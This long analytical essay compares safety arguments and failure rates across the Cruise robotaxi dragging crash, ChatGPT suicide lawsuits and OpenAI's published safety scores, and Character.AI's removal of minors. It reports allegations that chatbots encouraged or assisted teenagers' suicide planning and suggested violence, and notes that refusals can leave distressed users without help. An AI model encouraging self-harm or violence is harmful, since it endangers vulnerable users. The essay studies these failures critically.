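After the impact, the software inferred where the car had hit her from where it had last tracked her. She was so close that the relevant laser sensors could detect only one raised leg, bent towards the next lane, so the software placed her beside the car. The car was designed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but to move out of traffic after a side collision. It was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the lane's edge, so it set off to find somewhere else to stop.

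Exponent found no sign of hardware failure or software malfunction. After a collision, the system treats anything that isn't a vehicle as a possible pedestrian. The car pulled over on the assumption that it might have just hit a pedestrian, not because it failed to recognise a human being.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds, but it was already moving by then. *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024), a follow-up to Koopman's paper, argues that the car would have avoided the dragging entirely if it had waited for them to confirm it was safe to move. If the pedestrian's body had not interfered with the wheels, the car might have continued for up to 100 feet.

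### A million miles with the fault on board

Cruise's cars completed their first million driverless miles in February 2023. Cruise then announced that its cars had been in 54% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, and 73% fewer with a "meaningful risk of injury". Cruise's *Two-year study focuses on driving behavior of ridehail drivers in San Francisco* (2023) used a better estimate of the human collision rate and raised these figures to 65% and 74%.

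Cruise's *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark* puts the human rate at 11.76 collisions with a meaningful risk of injury per million miles. A 74% reduction therefore means Cruise's cars had three such collisions. With so few, the true reduction could have been anywhere from about 25% to 95%, and Cruise acknowledged that its record was still gaining statistical power. IIHS later counted 50 Cruise crashes serious enough to report to the police, but could not check the company's rate without its mileage.

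A fourth collision in that first million miles would have lowered the reduction from 74% to 66%. By October the cars had driven more than five million miles, and over that distance one more collision would have changed the figure by less than two percentage points. The comparison also includes collisions that other drivers start. Cruise's claim could therefore still be true after its car hit the woman, however badly she was injured.

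The claim did not cover the dragging. A crash rate counts a collision once, whether the car then stays still or drags somebody underneath it. Over the million miles, Cruise cars also had only five collisions with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles, and the Cruise car was stationary in all five, so the record did not show what one would do after running somebody over.

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) covers software produced from October 2021 to October 2023 and lists the defect as present in 100% of units. Cruise drove essentially all of its first million driverless miles in that period, so its cars already had the fault while it was building its favourable record. The company estimated that the fault could cause a collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, the chance of driving a million miles without such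 a collision was between 90% and 99%.

Even over many more miles, the crash rate would have been a poor way to find the fault. In 10 million miles, human drivers would have had about 118 collisions with a meaningful risk of injury, and the fault would have added at most about one to Cruise's total. But in a fleet driving 4 million miles a week, the distance Waymo's now covers, the same fault would put somebody at risk of serious injury at least twice a year, and perhaps every two or three weeks.

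### Chance failures and repeatable faults

Most patients who take natalizumab never develop PML, even in the highest-risk group, and doctors can't tell beforehand which patients will. This is a chance failure, meaning that the same treatment usually does no harm under the same known conditions. A repeatable design fault, by contrast, causes harm most or all of the time when certain conditions arise, and the harm is rare only because those conditions are rare.

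One event can reveal a repeatable fault because engineers can recreate the conditions. Cruise spent three weeks searching its driving data and running simulations, then wrote a software update that would have kept the car still. Its recall report doesn't give the share of simulated collisions in which the old software moved the car, which would have been the best evidence of how repeatable the fault was. But the fault would probably repeat, given the mechanism Exponent described.

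This is also why regulators could reasonably judge the whole fleet by one crash. The California DMV (2023), which licenses driverless cars, reasoned that Cruise's test vehicles might respond as the taxi had, even though they operated under a different permit.

Cruise had reached a similar conclusion before, when a speeding driver hit one of its cars during a left turn. The police blamed that driver, but Cruise still recalled its software to prevent a repeat of what it called a "one-time event". Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-029* describes another recall after one of its cars collided with a bus in March 2023.

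On 3 October, the day after the dragging, Cruise's engineers and safety staff asked whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix. Kyle Vogt, the chief executive, and Gil West, the chief operating officer, decided that the data did not justify grounding it, given the cars' overall safety record. Vogt reportedly called the crash an "edge case". But the engineers were asking how to improve the detection of pedestrians underneath the car or beyond the area right next to it, and the overall record had almost no bearing on that.

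Vogt may have been right that a repeat was unlikely within a few weeks. At the rate Cruise later estimated, a fleet that had driven about five million miles in its history would probably not have dragged anyone else that month. But he did not have that estimate on 3 October, and there may have been a less disruptive precaution than grounding the fleet. Cruise could have made its cars stay put after any collision until a remote operator had checked the scene. That would have blocked some traffic, and Koopman suspects that public anger about stranded robotaxis had encouraged Cruise to make them move quickly. Even so, a short wait would have been a proportionate way to avoid dragging someone.

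### How much detail belongs in the description

A more serious version of Vogt's defence is that any rare crash looks new when described in enough detail. In this one, a woman crossed against the signal, waved at oncoming traffic, tumbled over a Nissan and landed in front of a driverless taxi. Cruise staff called the demand to plan for this an "insane hypothetical". That exact sequence will probably never happen again, but the same is true of almost every crash, so a company could use this reasoning to dismiss them all. A critic could also misuse the detail, by claiming that every crash refutes a safety argument because the argument didn't list that exact sequence. Describing the event only as "a collision" has the opposite problem, because the average then doesn't show that the woman was dragged.

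A sensible description keeps only the details that affected what the car did. The Nissan was the reason the woman was on the ground, but the software would presumably have responded the same way to a cyclist who had fallen just as low and close. Cruise's recall report uses roughly this level of detail in an example of what could trigger the fault, in which the car hits a pedestrian who is already low on the ground in front of it.

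The faulty map contributed to this crash. If the software had correctly placed the car in the outermost lane, the car would have had no reason to move. In any other lane, however, the software would presumably have tried to pull over even with a perfect map, so the map error does not belong in the general description of the fault.

Once investigators have described what happened at the right level, they can ask whether the same design would repeat the harm whenever these conditions recur, and whether the safety argument had claimed to handle them. For the dragging, the answer to both is almost certainly yes. Cruise had designed the software to respond to a collision with a manoeuvre that would minimise further risk, but the one it selected here made the injury worse. That disproves the claim, whatever the crash rate, and the company should reopen that part of the argument before its cars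 meet the same conditions again.

If the design would repeat the harm but the argument omitted the conditions, the developer has missed a hazard and must deal with it or keep the product away from it. If the harm would rarely recur under the same conditions, investigators should add it to the count and compare the total with the accepted rate.

The first impact is less clear-cut. Software that ignores possible collisions between other road users would probably drive on again, so this failure also looks repeatable. But Cruise had publicly claimed only that its cars had fewer collisions than human drivers, and a human driver would probably have hit the pedestrian too. Koopman notes that the industry often promotes its cars' superior sensors and superhuman reactions, and the first impact would have contradicted a safety argument that relied on those. This gives companies a reason to claim as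 little as possible, so a regulator has to specify which situations a safety argument must cover.

### Consequences of the injury, the fault and the silence

The injury by itself had few regulatory consequences for Cruise. The police found that the Nissan's driver, who had fled, was most at fault, and the California DMV's criticism in its orders was of what the Cruise car did after it first stopped. NHTSA did open an investigation on 16 October into whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians. NHTSA said it had two reports of crashes involving pedestrians and two of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks.

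The design fault led to the recall and was one of the reasons for the suspension. The California DMV's *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that the cars were not safe for public use because they might respond badly to a collision with a pedestrian. The other reason was that Cruise had not told the DMV about the dragging.

An engineer had told colleagues about the dragging at 3:45 on the morning after the crash, and more than 100 employees knew about it before Cruise met its regulators that day. Cruise planned to play a 45-second video and answer questions. The internet connection was poor, and nobody mentioned the dragging to the DMV or NHTSA. Cruise's one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA also omitted it. The DMV says the footage it saw ended when the car first stopped, and that it learned of the dragging from another agency.

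The law firm Quinn Emanuel concluded that Cruise had tried to show the whole video and had not set out to deceive anyone. But the firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. It also reported that, according to notes from a preparatory meeting, a senior Cruise lawyer considered the dragging the "biggest issue".

| Date | Consequence | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
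| 24 October 2023 | California suspends Cruise's permits for driverless taxis and driverless testing | Fault and disclosure |
| 26 October 2023 | Cruise decides to pause its driverless fleet everywhere | Fault, suspension and loss of trust |
| 2 November 2023 | Cruise files a recall of 950 software units | Fault |
| June 2024 | California's utilities commission approves a $112,500 penalty | Disclosure |
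| September 2024 | NHTSA imposes a $1.5 million penalty | Disclosure |
| November 2024 | Cruise admits filing a false report and agrees to a $500,000 criminal fine | Disclosure |

All three penalties were for what Cruise had failed to report. Vogt also resigned, and the company dismissed nine executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024).

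Koopman thinks the disclosure failure, more than the crash, arguably forced Cruise to shut down its operations. That failure made the suspension harder to lift, but the safety finding alone justified keeping the cars off the road until Cruise had fixed them. The suspension was also limited. California DMV's *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) still allowed the company to test with a safety driver, who could have stopped the car from moving off.

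Cruise's failure to disclose the dragging was itself a safety problem. Researchers calculate crash rates from the same kind of NHTSA report that left the dragging out. If the DMV had not heard about it from another agency, it might have kept treating the crash as one more collision started by a human driver.

In December 2024 General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis, citing growing competition and the time and money needed to expand the business. Cruise had lost more than a year of driverless service in San Francisco because of the crash and its aftermath, but no one can say whether General Motors would have kept funding the robotaxis if the crash had not happened.

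## ChatGPT: suicides and the failure rates OpenAI has published

In April 2025 Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. His parents sued the company that August, and other families and nine American states have since sued too. OpenAI has published many test scores and, since 2026, estimates of how often ChatGPT gives unacceptable answers in ordinary use. It does not appear to have published a limit on those failures or its reasons for accepting them, so nobody can say whether a death like Adam's falls within the risk it accepted.

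### What OpenAI measured in October 2025

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's users in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, according to The Daily Aus' *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress each week*, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week.

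The true number could be quite different. Suicidal conversations are such a small share of the total that OpenAI has to accept some false alarms to find most of them. If its detector wrongly flagged 0.05% of users, those users would make up 400,000 of the 1.2 million.

OpenAI also compared an October 2025 update of GPT-5 with the version from that August. GPT-5 came out four months after Adam Raine died, so these scores are for newer models than the one he used.

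| Measure | Result | Where OpenAI measured it |
|---|---|---|
| Users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% a week | Ordinary use |
| Messages with explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent | 0.05% | Ordinary use |
| Fall in the rate of self-harm answers short of desired behaviour | 65% | Ordinary use |
| Answers that met desired behaviour, new version against old | 91% against 77% | More than 1,000 hard test conversations |
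| Reliability in long conversations | Over 95% | Hard test conversations |
| How often clinicians agreed with each other about an answer | 71–77% | Answers on serious mental health situations |

Only the 65% reduction describes the update's effect on real users, and it is given without the starting rate. It could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 0.1% to 0.035%. The starting rate matters a great deal because 1.2 million people a week have these conversations.

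The clinicians' disagreement makes it harder to set a limit on failures. Two clinicians who each approved 80% of answers at random would agree 68% of the time, so 71% agreement might be only slightly better than chance, depending on how many answers the actual clinicians approved. They presumably agree more often about the worst answers, such as instructions for self-harm, than about tone or wording, so a limit that covered only the worst answers would be much easier to apply.

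### Why 9% of 1.2 million is the wrong sum

Combining two rows of the table may give a misleading figure. If 9% of the 1.2 million people who talk to ChatGPT about suicide each week got a bad answer, that would be 108,000 people a week.

But OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) says that OpenAI built the test conversations around cases its existing models were not yet handling well, and that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

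A made-up example shows how little such a score can reveal about ordinary use. Suppose an old model mishandles 1,000 out of a million suicidal conversations, and the developer turns those 1,000 into a test. An updated model passes 91% of them and fails 90. If it handles all the other conversations well, its real failure rate is 90 in a million, a thousandth of the 9% on the test. But if it also fails one in a thousand of the conversations that the old model handled well, it has 1,089 failures in a million, which is more than the old model had, and its test score is still 91%.

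The two figures also measure different things. The 0.15% is a share of the people who use ChatGPT in a week, and the 9% is the share of test conversations in which its answer fell short of what OpenAI wanted. Some of those answers may have been dangerous, and others may only have lacked a helpline number.

The real failure rate per answer is probably far below 9%, but many people could still get a bad answer at some point. If one answer in 10,000 were bad and failures were independent, someone who received 2,000 answers about suicide over several months would have an 18% chance of getting at least one bad answer.

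### Later models and changing tests

OpenAI has published scores for most of its newer models, but it keeps changing the tests, so the scores don't form a single series. In the October addendum, the update scored 93.3% on conversations about an intent to self-harm, up from 87.4% for the August version. In OpenAI's table from the following month, both versions scored 89.3%. On requests for self-harm instructions, the update gained 8.5 points in both tables. A change in the test conversations probably explains why the intent scores differ, but a reader who saw only one table would misjudge how stable these scores are.

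OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) reports early results from live experiments, in which some users got the new model and others got the old one. GPT-5.1 Instant, the everyday version, did about as well as its predecessor on self-harm. OpenAI had little statistical confidence in this result because failures were very rare and the experiments were fairly small.

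In March 2026 OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user in distress holds a long conversation with the model, and a grader checks every reply. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the version it released that August, gives self-harm scores for six models:

| Model | Hard test conversations | Simulated long conversations |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84.6% | 81.6% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 84.4% | 83.9% |
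| GPT-5.5 Instant, May update | 87.5% | 85.2% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, June update | 93.7% | 96.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August | 93.4% | 90.1% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, August | 93.2% | 91.1% |

In long conversations, GPT-5.6 Sol lost more than half of the large improvement made by the June update. The share of replies that broke OpenAI's policy tripled from 3.3% to 9.9%. In a simulated conversation with 20 replies, that is an increase from fewer than one bad reply to about two, on average. OpenAI reported that the decline in performance was statistically significant and released the model in ChatGPT anyway.

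OpenAI's explanation was that live experiments had not shown an increase in undesirable answers about self-harm. This evidence is relevant because the simulated users are deliberately difficult and real users are the people at risk. Its strength depends on how many conversations the experiments covered. Suppose one reply in 100,000 is bad and a new model triples that rate. An experiment with 100,000 replies would find three bad ones on average, but it would have a 20% chance of finding one or none, which would look like no change.

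OpenAI promised to keep monitoring the model and to investigate why the two kinds of test gave different results. It had made the same promise, in almost the same words, when it released GPT-5.3 Instant in March. Five months later, it was still releasing models without knowing which kind of test was more reliable.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains for the next model on conversations about self-harm in which no single message reveals what the user intends. Astra also scored higher than GPT-5.6 Sol in all six categories of tests for users under 18. OpenAI again warned against treating those scores as estimates of how often the model fails in typical use.

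### A failure rate without a limit

By then OpenAI had a way to estimate how often failures occur. OpenAI takes real conversations with the current model, removes the last reply, has the new model write a replacement, and grades the replacement automatically. It tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations, after removing identifying information. It had published early estimates of this kind for GPT-5.4 Thinking in March 2026.

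OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) charts the forecast number of bad replies per 100,000 in each category. It predicts that 0.02% of GPT-5.6 Sol's replies will break the mental health policy, down from 0.03% for GPT-5.5. The only other significant change it predicts is a rise in disallowed sexual content, so it predicts no significant change for self-harm.

These forecasts are much closer to what a safety argument needs than any score on hard tests. However, the new model writes only the last reply in a conversation the old model has shaped, so this method would probably miss a new model that gradually became more compliant over fifty of its own replies. That weakness matters for suicide in particular. The forecasts also leave out people who don't let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. On the other hand, they don't account for safeguards outside the model, such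 as automatic blocking, so users should see fewer bad replies than forecast.

Dividing these rates by the earlier estimates also wouldn't show how often ChatGPT fails a person in crisis. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that 0.01% of messages showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Dividing 0.02% by that would give a failure rate of 200%. The two figures don't necessarily conflict, because they cover different sets of conversations (the mental health policy also includes isolated delusions) and the automatic graders make mistakes.

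OpenAI still doesn't state a limit. It comes closest in the July card's discussion of the rise in disallowed sexual content, where it judges that the absolute rate "remains low" and that the model meets its "safety bar". It gives no number for that bar there, so an outsider cannot tell how much worse the model could have been before missing it.

For suicide, a proper acceptance of the risk might state how many conversations with explicit suicidal intent, per million, may end in encouragement or instructions, and what OpenAI would do if the number rose above that. It would also have to explain why that many is tolerable. OpenAI has part of a reason, since it believes ChatGPT can be a supportive place for people to work through their feelings and can guide them towards friends, family or a professional. Someone desperate at four in the morning may have nobody else to talk to. But OpenAI hasn't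 weighed this benefit against a stated number of failures.

The FDA had no stated limit for natalizumab either, but it knew how many patients the drug had harmed. OpenAI's figures count bad replies, and nobody knows how many of those replies led to harm.

### Suicides that would have happened anyway

The world suicide rate is about 9 per 100,000 people a year. At that rate, about 72,000 of 800 million people would die by suicide in a year, or nearly 200 a day, if ChatGPT had no effect on anyone. Some of them would have told ChatGPT about their plans.

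This is only a rough figure, because ChatGPT's users differ from the rest of the world in age, country and health. A rate of 6 per 100,000 would give 48,000 deaths, and a rate of 12 would give 96,000. A large effect could go undetected within that range. If ChatGPT raised or lowered its users' risk by 1%, about 720 more or fewer people would die each year, and nobody could detect the change from the total.

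A list of people who died after confiding in ChatGPT doesn't show that it has increased the number of suicides, because we would expect such a list even if it had prevented more deaths than it caused. The harm could also be greater than the lawsuits allege, since many families may never see the conversations.

Comparing users with non-users would have the same problem as the observational studies of antidepressants, because people who are already in distress may be more likely to confide in a chatbot. OpenAI's live experiments could avoid this problem if they assign models to users at random. But they compare what the models write, so they provide no evidence of whether more or fewer users died.

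Waymo has driven too few miles for a good comparison of deaths, but OpenAI has more than enough users for one. A randomised comparison would need roughly 17 million people in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a 10% difference in suicides. Each group would be about 2% of ChatGPT's weekly users. It would be wrong to give anyone weaker safeguards on purpose, but OpenAI could randomise the order in which people receive an improvement. Finding out who has died would be harder, because OpenAI would have to link accounts to death records, and many users would reasonably object.

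### What a transcript can show

A transcript can show whether a safeguard worked, even though it can't show what would have happened without ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) says the company has trained its models since early 2023 not to give self-harm instructions and to steer people towards help. If ChatGPT gave such instructions in a transcript, the safeguard failed, whether or not the person would have died anyway. Similarly, a Waymo that drives past a stopped school bus has failed even if no child was crossing.

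Matthew and Maria Raine make both kinds of claim in their suit. Tech Justice Law Project (2025), an advocacy group on the parents' legal team, summarises their allegation that ChatGPT validated, encouraged and assisted their son's suicide planning over several months. In the *Raine v. OpenAI Complaint*, they sue OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, for defective design, failure to warn and negligence, among other things. Los Angeles Times (2025) reports that they accuse the company of putting engagement ahead of safety in its design choices.

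OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. According to its court filing, reported in Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and he had told it of recurring suicidal thoughts that began several years before he first used it. OpenAI's *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) adds that the complaint quotes his chats selectively. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed.

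In the filing, OpenAI also blames "misuse" and "unforeseeable use", according to an NBC report quoted by LexisNexis. OpenAI's policies forbid using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. According to PC Gamer, the family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and objected that OpenAI was trying to blame everyone else, including Adam.

All of this comes from the two sides, not from a court's findings. Even if OpenAI is right about every fact, some of its points support a safety argument more than others.

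Adam's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to what caused his death, but they aren't evidence that the safeguards worked, because the safeguards exist for people who have such thoughts.

The 100 referrals show that one safeguard often worked, but not what ChatGPT wrote the rest of the time. According to court documents cited by The Daily Aus, Adam and the chatbot mentioned suicide almost 1,300 times, and he was spending nearly four hours a day on ChatGPT before his death. A chatbot can urge someone to call a helpline 100 times and still help him with his suicide plan. If the transcripts show that ChatGPT gave Adam such help, the claim that it wouldn't do so is false.

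The misuse defence is the weakest of these on safety grounds, however a court rules on it, because a safety argument has to cover the way people actually use a product. OpenAI had clearly foreseen conversations like these, since it had trained its models for them for more than two years before Adam died. Six months after his death, it estimated that more than a million people a week were having them.

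OpenAI has not argued in its defense that the death was one of the failures it had allowed for. It would have trouble doing so without a stated limit.

### Safeguards that weaken as a conversation goes on

On 26 August 2025, the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly suggest a suicide hotline when someone first mentions suicide but, many messages later, give an answer that its safeguards are supposed to prevent. OpenAI also acknowledged that its classifiers, the programs that block harmful content, had failed to block some of it because they rated it as less serious than it was.

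A bad answer after 300 messages is more than a chance failure, because OpenAI has said that long conversations make such answers more likely. This does not establish what happened in Adam's conversations. The fault is less predictable than the one that made the Cruise car drive on, because the chatbot won't fail in every long conversation. But engineers can still recreate long conversations, measure how much worse the safeguards get, and work on reducing that decline.

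A failure rate averaged over all conversations would hide most of the extra risk in long ones. If 1% of conversations are long and the safeguards fail 20 times as often in them, the overall failure rate is only 19% higher than if every conversation were short. People who talk to ChatGPT for hours a day face most of the extra risk, and they may well be lonelier and more distressed than the average user.

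The admission also weakens the case for relying on several layers of protection. If a conversation darkens gradually, the model may adapt to it while no single message is serious enough for the classifier to block. Both safeguards would then fail in the same conversations, and multiplying their separate failure rates would greatly underestimate how often that happens.

OpenAI wrote that it had learned of this weakness "over time", so it knew before the lawsuit, though it didn't say for how long. Once it knew, evidence from short conversations alone was no longer enough to support a claim that its safeguards worked. OpenAI therefore had a reason to re-examine that claim whether or not anyone had died.

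### The states' suits

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026 under the state's consumer-protection and public-nuisance laws. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that the company knew ChatGPT was dangerous but promoted it as safe and reliable and assured parents that it was suitable for teenagers. Florida also wants to hold Altman personally liable.

On 14 October, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed similar suits in their own courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes the main charge as unfounded claims of safety. The states' examples of harm include suicide, violence, dangerous medical advice and delusions. Some of the suits also concern data collection and autonomous agents.

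Private suits have also multiplied. A Canadian mother sued OpenAI in June 2026 over her daughter's suicide (Law360, *OpenAI Hit With Another Suit Claiming ChatGPT Aided Suicide*). Tech Justice Law and its partners filed a dozen complaints before October and four more after that. A single coordinated proceeding in California now covers many of them.

*Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) includes OpenAI's response to the states. The company points to its protections for young users, says that "no system can be perfect", and says it wants to work with states on rules for the whole industry.

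The states' main charge concerns whether OpenAI's public statements matched what it knew, so it depends less than the Raines' suit does on what caused any particular death. No system can be perfect, and a parent deciding whether to allow ChatGPT needs to know how imperfect it is. If OpenAI had published a failure rate and a limit, the states could have tested a specific claim, and OpenAI could have defended that claim more easily than the word "safe".

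### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI has made many changes since August 2025. Some treat a symptom by making bad answers less common or less harmful. Others revise OpenAI's assumptions about who is at risk, which harms it must prevent, or where the danger arises.

| Change | Date | Repair or revision |
|---|---|---|
| More access to crisis hotlines; reminders to take a break | By October 2025 | Repair |
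| Sensitive conversations go to safer models | By October 2025 | Repair |
| GPT-5 update trained to recognise distress | October 2025 | Repair |
| Emotional reliance, psychosis and mania join the standard safety tests | From October 2025 | Revision: more harms count |
| Parental controls | Promised in August 2025, since introduced | Repair that relies on parents |
| Simulated long conversations in testing | March 2026 | Revision: safeguards must last the whole conversation |
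| Notes that carry warning signs from one chat to the next | May 2026 | Both: risk can build up across chats |
| Separate published tests for users under 18 | August 2026 | Revision: one standard does not suit everyone |

ChatGPT used to treat a worrying request in a new chat as if the user had never mentioned suicide before. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that OpenAI keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious concern. The notes are an example of a repair that follows from a revised claim. On GPT-5.5 Instant, safe answers rose by 39% in test cases about suicide and self-harm that spanned several chats. Within single long conversations, OpenAI's updates raised them by 50%. Both figures are relative gains, so the second could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

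OpenAI went further for teenagers. In August 2025 it acknowledged that it had first specified one ideal behaviour for all users and only later begun adding protections for those it knew were under 18. It now tries to predict users' ages and trains its models to a stricter standard for anyone it believes is under 18. Its competitor Character.AI decided instead to exclude minors from open-ended chats.

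Stricter safeguards could also do harm, as the antidepressant warning may have done. A distressed person who gets a refusal might then talk to nobody. OpenAI measures how often its models refuse harmless requests, and Astra did better on this than earlier models, but such a test can't show whether people who are refused talk to someone else.

The long-conversation tests were the most useful revision, because they addressed the weakness OpenAI had admitted. In August 2026 a new model did worse on these tests than the one it would replace, and OpenAI released it anyway. OpenAI does not appear to have set a score beforehand that would have stopped the release.

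## Character.AI: removing minors without a measured failure rate

In November 2025 Character.AI, a service on which people chat with invented characters, stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Unlike OpenAI, which had at least published test scores, Character.AI does not appear to have published a failure rate or a safety argument for minors, so nobody could say whether the deaths that families blamed on the service fell within an accepted risk. Removing minors was probably right, but the company did little to find out how this would affect them.

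### From a lawsuit to a bankruptcy sale

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google, which had close business ties to the company. She alleged that the chatbots had emotionally and sexually abused her son, leading to his death. The company argued that its chatbots' output was protected speech. In May 2025 federal judge Anne Conway declined to accept this argument at such an early stage and let most of the case proceed, including the claim that the app was a defective product. At that stage a judge has to assume that the plaintiff's allegations are true, so the ruling did not establish what the chatbots did.

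More families sued. *Character.AI bans teens from talking to its chatbots amid mounting lawsuits* (Nolan, 2025) describes a Texas suit in which two families alleged that a chatbot had told a child to harm himself and suggested that killing his parents could be a reasonable response to limits on his screen time. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, was also asking seven companies how their chatbots affected children. On 29 October 2025, Character.AI announced that it would limit minors to two hours of chat a day, then lower the limit, and end open-ended chat for them by 25 November. Minors could still make videos and stories with their characters.

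Character.AI settled several of the families' suits in January 2026, including Garcia's, so no court has decided whether a chatbot contributed to Sewell's death. Some researchers treat the allegation as fact. For instance, *Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (Liao, Lim et al., 2026) says that a chatbot encouraged him to kill himself.

Character.AI filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It blamed legal, regulatory and operational difficulties in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026). It planned to sell its platform and the chats from more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

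The company announced a winning bid of more than $32 million on 2 December. According to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the buyer will not receive the accounts of under-18 users or the associated data. The bankruptcy court still has to approve the sale and has scheduled a hearing for 7 and 8 December. The attorneys general had also asked for protection of chats that users wrote as minors. The announced terms may not cover someone who was 17 in 2025 and is 18 now, or a child who registered with a false date of birth.

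### What the company knew

Character.AI said it was responding to news reports and questions from regulators. It also expressed concern about how open-ended chat might affect teenagers "even when content controls work perfectly" (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Harrison Dupré's *Character.AI, Accused of Driving Teens to Suicide, Says It Will Ban Minors* reports that the announcement cited no internal safety research. In a Mashable interview reproduced in Creative Collaboration's *Character.AI* (2025), chief executive Karandeep Anand denied that specific safety concerns had prompted the decision. He referred to unanswered questions about the long-term effects on teenagers and to OpenAI's admission about long conversations.

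Two months earlier, Anand had told *Wired* that his six-year-old daughter loved the app. He said its notices made clear that the chats were role-play, so users would never mistake a character for a real companion. This was the closest the company came to arguing publicly that the app was safe for children, and the evidence is against it. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* (Namvarpour, Chang and Razi, 2026) analysed 3,930 Reddit posts that a classifier had judged relevant to teenagers. Users who knew that a companion was artificial still described guilt, grief and distress. The researchers searched for posts about attachment and distress, so they can't say how common such reactions are, but even a few contradict Anand's claim.

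In September 2025 two campaign groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, reported 669 harmful interactions in 50 hours of chat on accounts registered to children, or one every four or five minutes. The testers were adults posing as children, so their figure, like OpenAI's scores on hard tests, doesn't show how often ordinary conversations are harmful. Character.AI reviewed the findings, concluded that only some of the conversations broke its rules, and adjusted its filters.

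The company had the chat logs, and Hong reports that it assigned internal risk scores to users it flagged. It could have used these to produce a better figure by estimating how often minors mentioned self-harm and how often the chatbots replied badly. But the rate of bad replies would not have measured the hazard that the company itself described, because a lonely boy can give up his friends for a chatbot that never writes anything objectionable. To measure that harm, the company would have had to track teenagers' sleep, schoolwork and friendships.

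### Acting before a rate is known

Character.AI had far fewer users than ChatGPT, so waiting for death records to prove harm would have been impractical. According to SiliconANGLE, removing minors affected about 10% of 20 million users, or 2 million minors. At the suicide rate for Americans aged 15 to 19, about 200 of them would die by suicide each year even without the chatbots. If the chatbots raised that number by 5%, ten more children would die each year. Even researchers who knew the expected number exactly would need about 16 years of records to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

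So the company had to decide on weaker evidence, and there were good reasons to be cautious. A suicide can't be undone, and a 14-year-old is much less able to weigh the risk than an adult who signs a consent form for natalizumab. The product also encourages attachment. eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, notes that the company marketed it as "AI that feels alive". *Restoration, Exploration and Transformation* (2026), a study of young users, describes how new characters emailed people to draw them into more conversations.

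The benefit to teenagers was uncertain. Common Sense Media, an American non-profit that rates technology for families, accepts that the chatbots might help with loneliness but considers the evidence weak. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (2025) cites a four-week experiment in which heavier daily chatbot use was correlated with more loneliness and emotional dependence. This doesn't show that the chatbots caused the loneliness, since lonely people may chat more. The evidence of harm from heavy use is therefore not much better than the evidence of benefit.

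Character.AI could also have easily reversed the restriction if it turned out to be a mistake, because it let minors keep their chat histories. But being able to reverse a decision only helps if someone checks whether to do so, and Anand said the decision would stand whatever users thought of it. The bankruptcy has made a reversal much harder, because the teenagers' accounts will not go to the new owner if the sale closes as announced.

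### Losing a companion, or lying to keep one

Sewell Setzer's death is a reason to worry about children suddenly losing access to a chatbot. According to KQED's *AI Safety Expert Warns Parents to Watch Kids*, his mother had taken away his phone as a punishment, and he became despondent. She later interpreted his despondency as a mix of withdrawal and grief. Jodi Halpern, a bioethicist at Berkeley, supported removing minors but warned that some children might feel as if their best friend had died. She asked California's health department to alert parents. Character.AI gave users 27 days' notice, gradually reduced their time limits, and provided a list of mental health resources. Robbie Torney of Common Sense Media wanted a slower phase-out and direct help from clinicians for children in distress.

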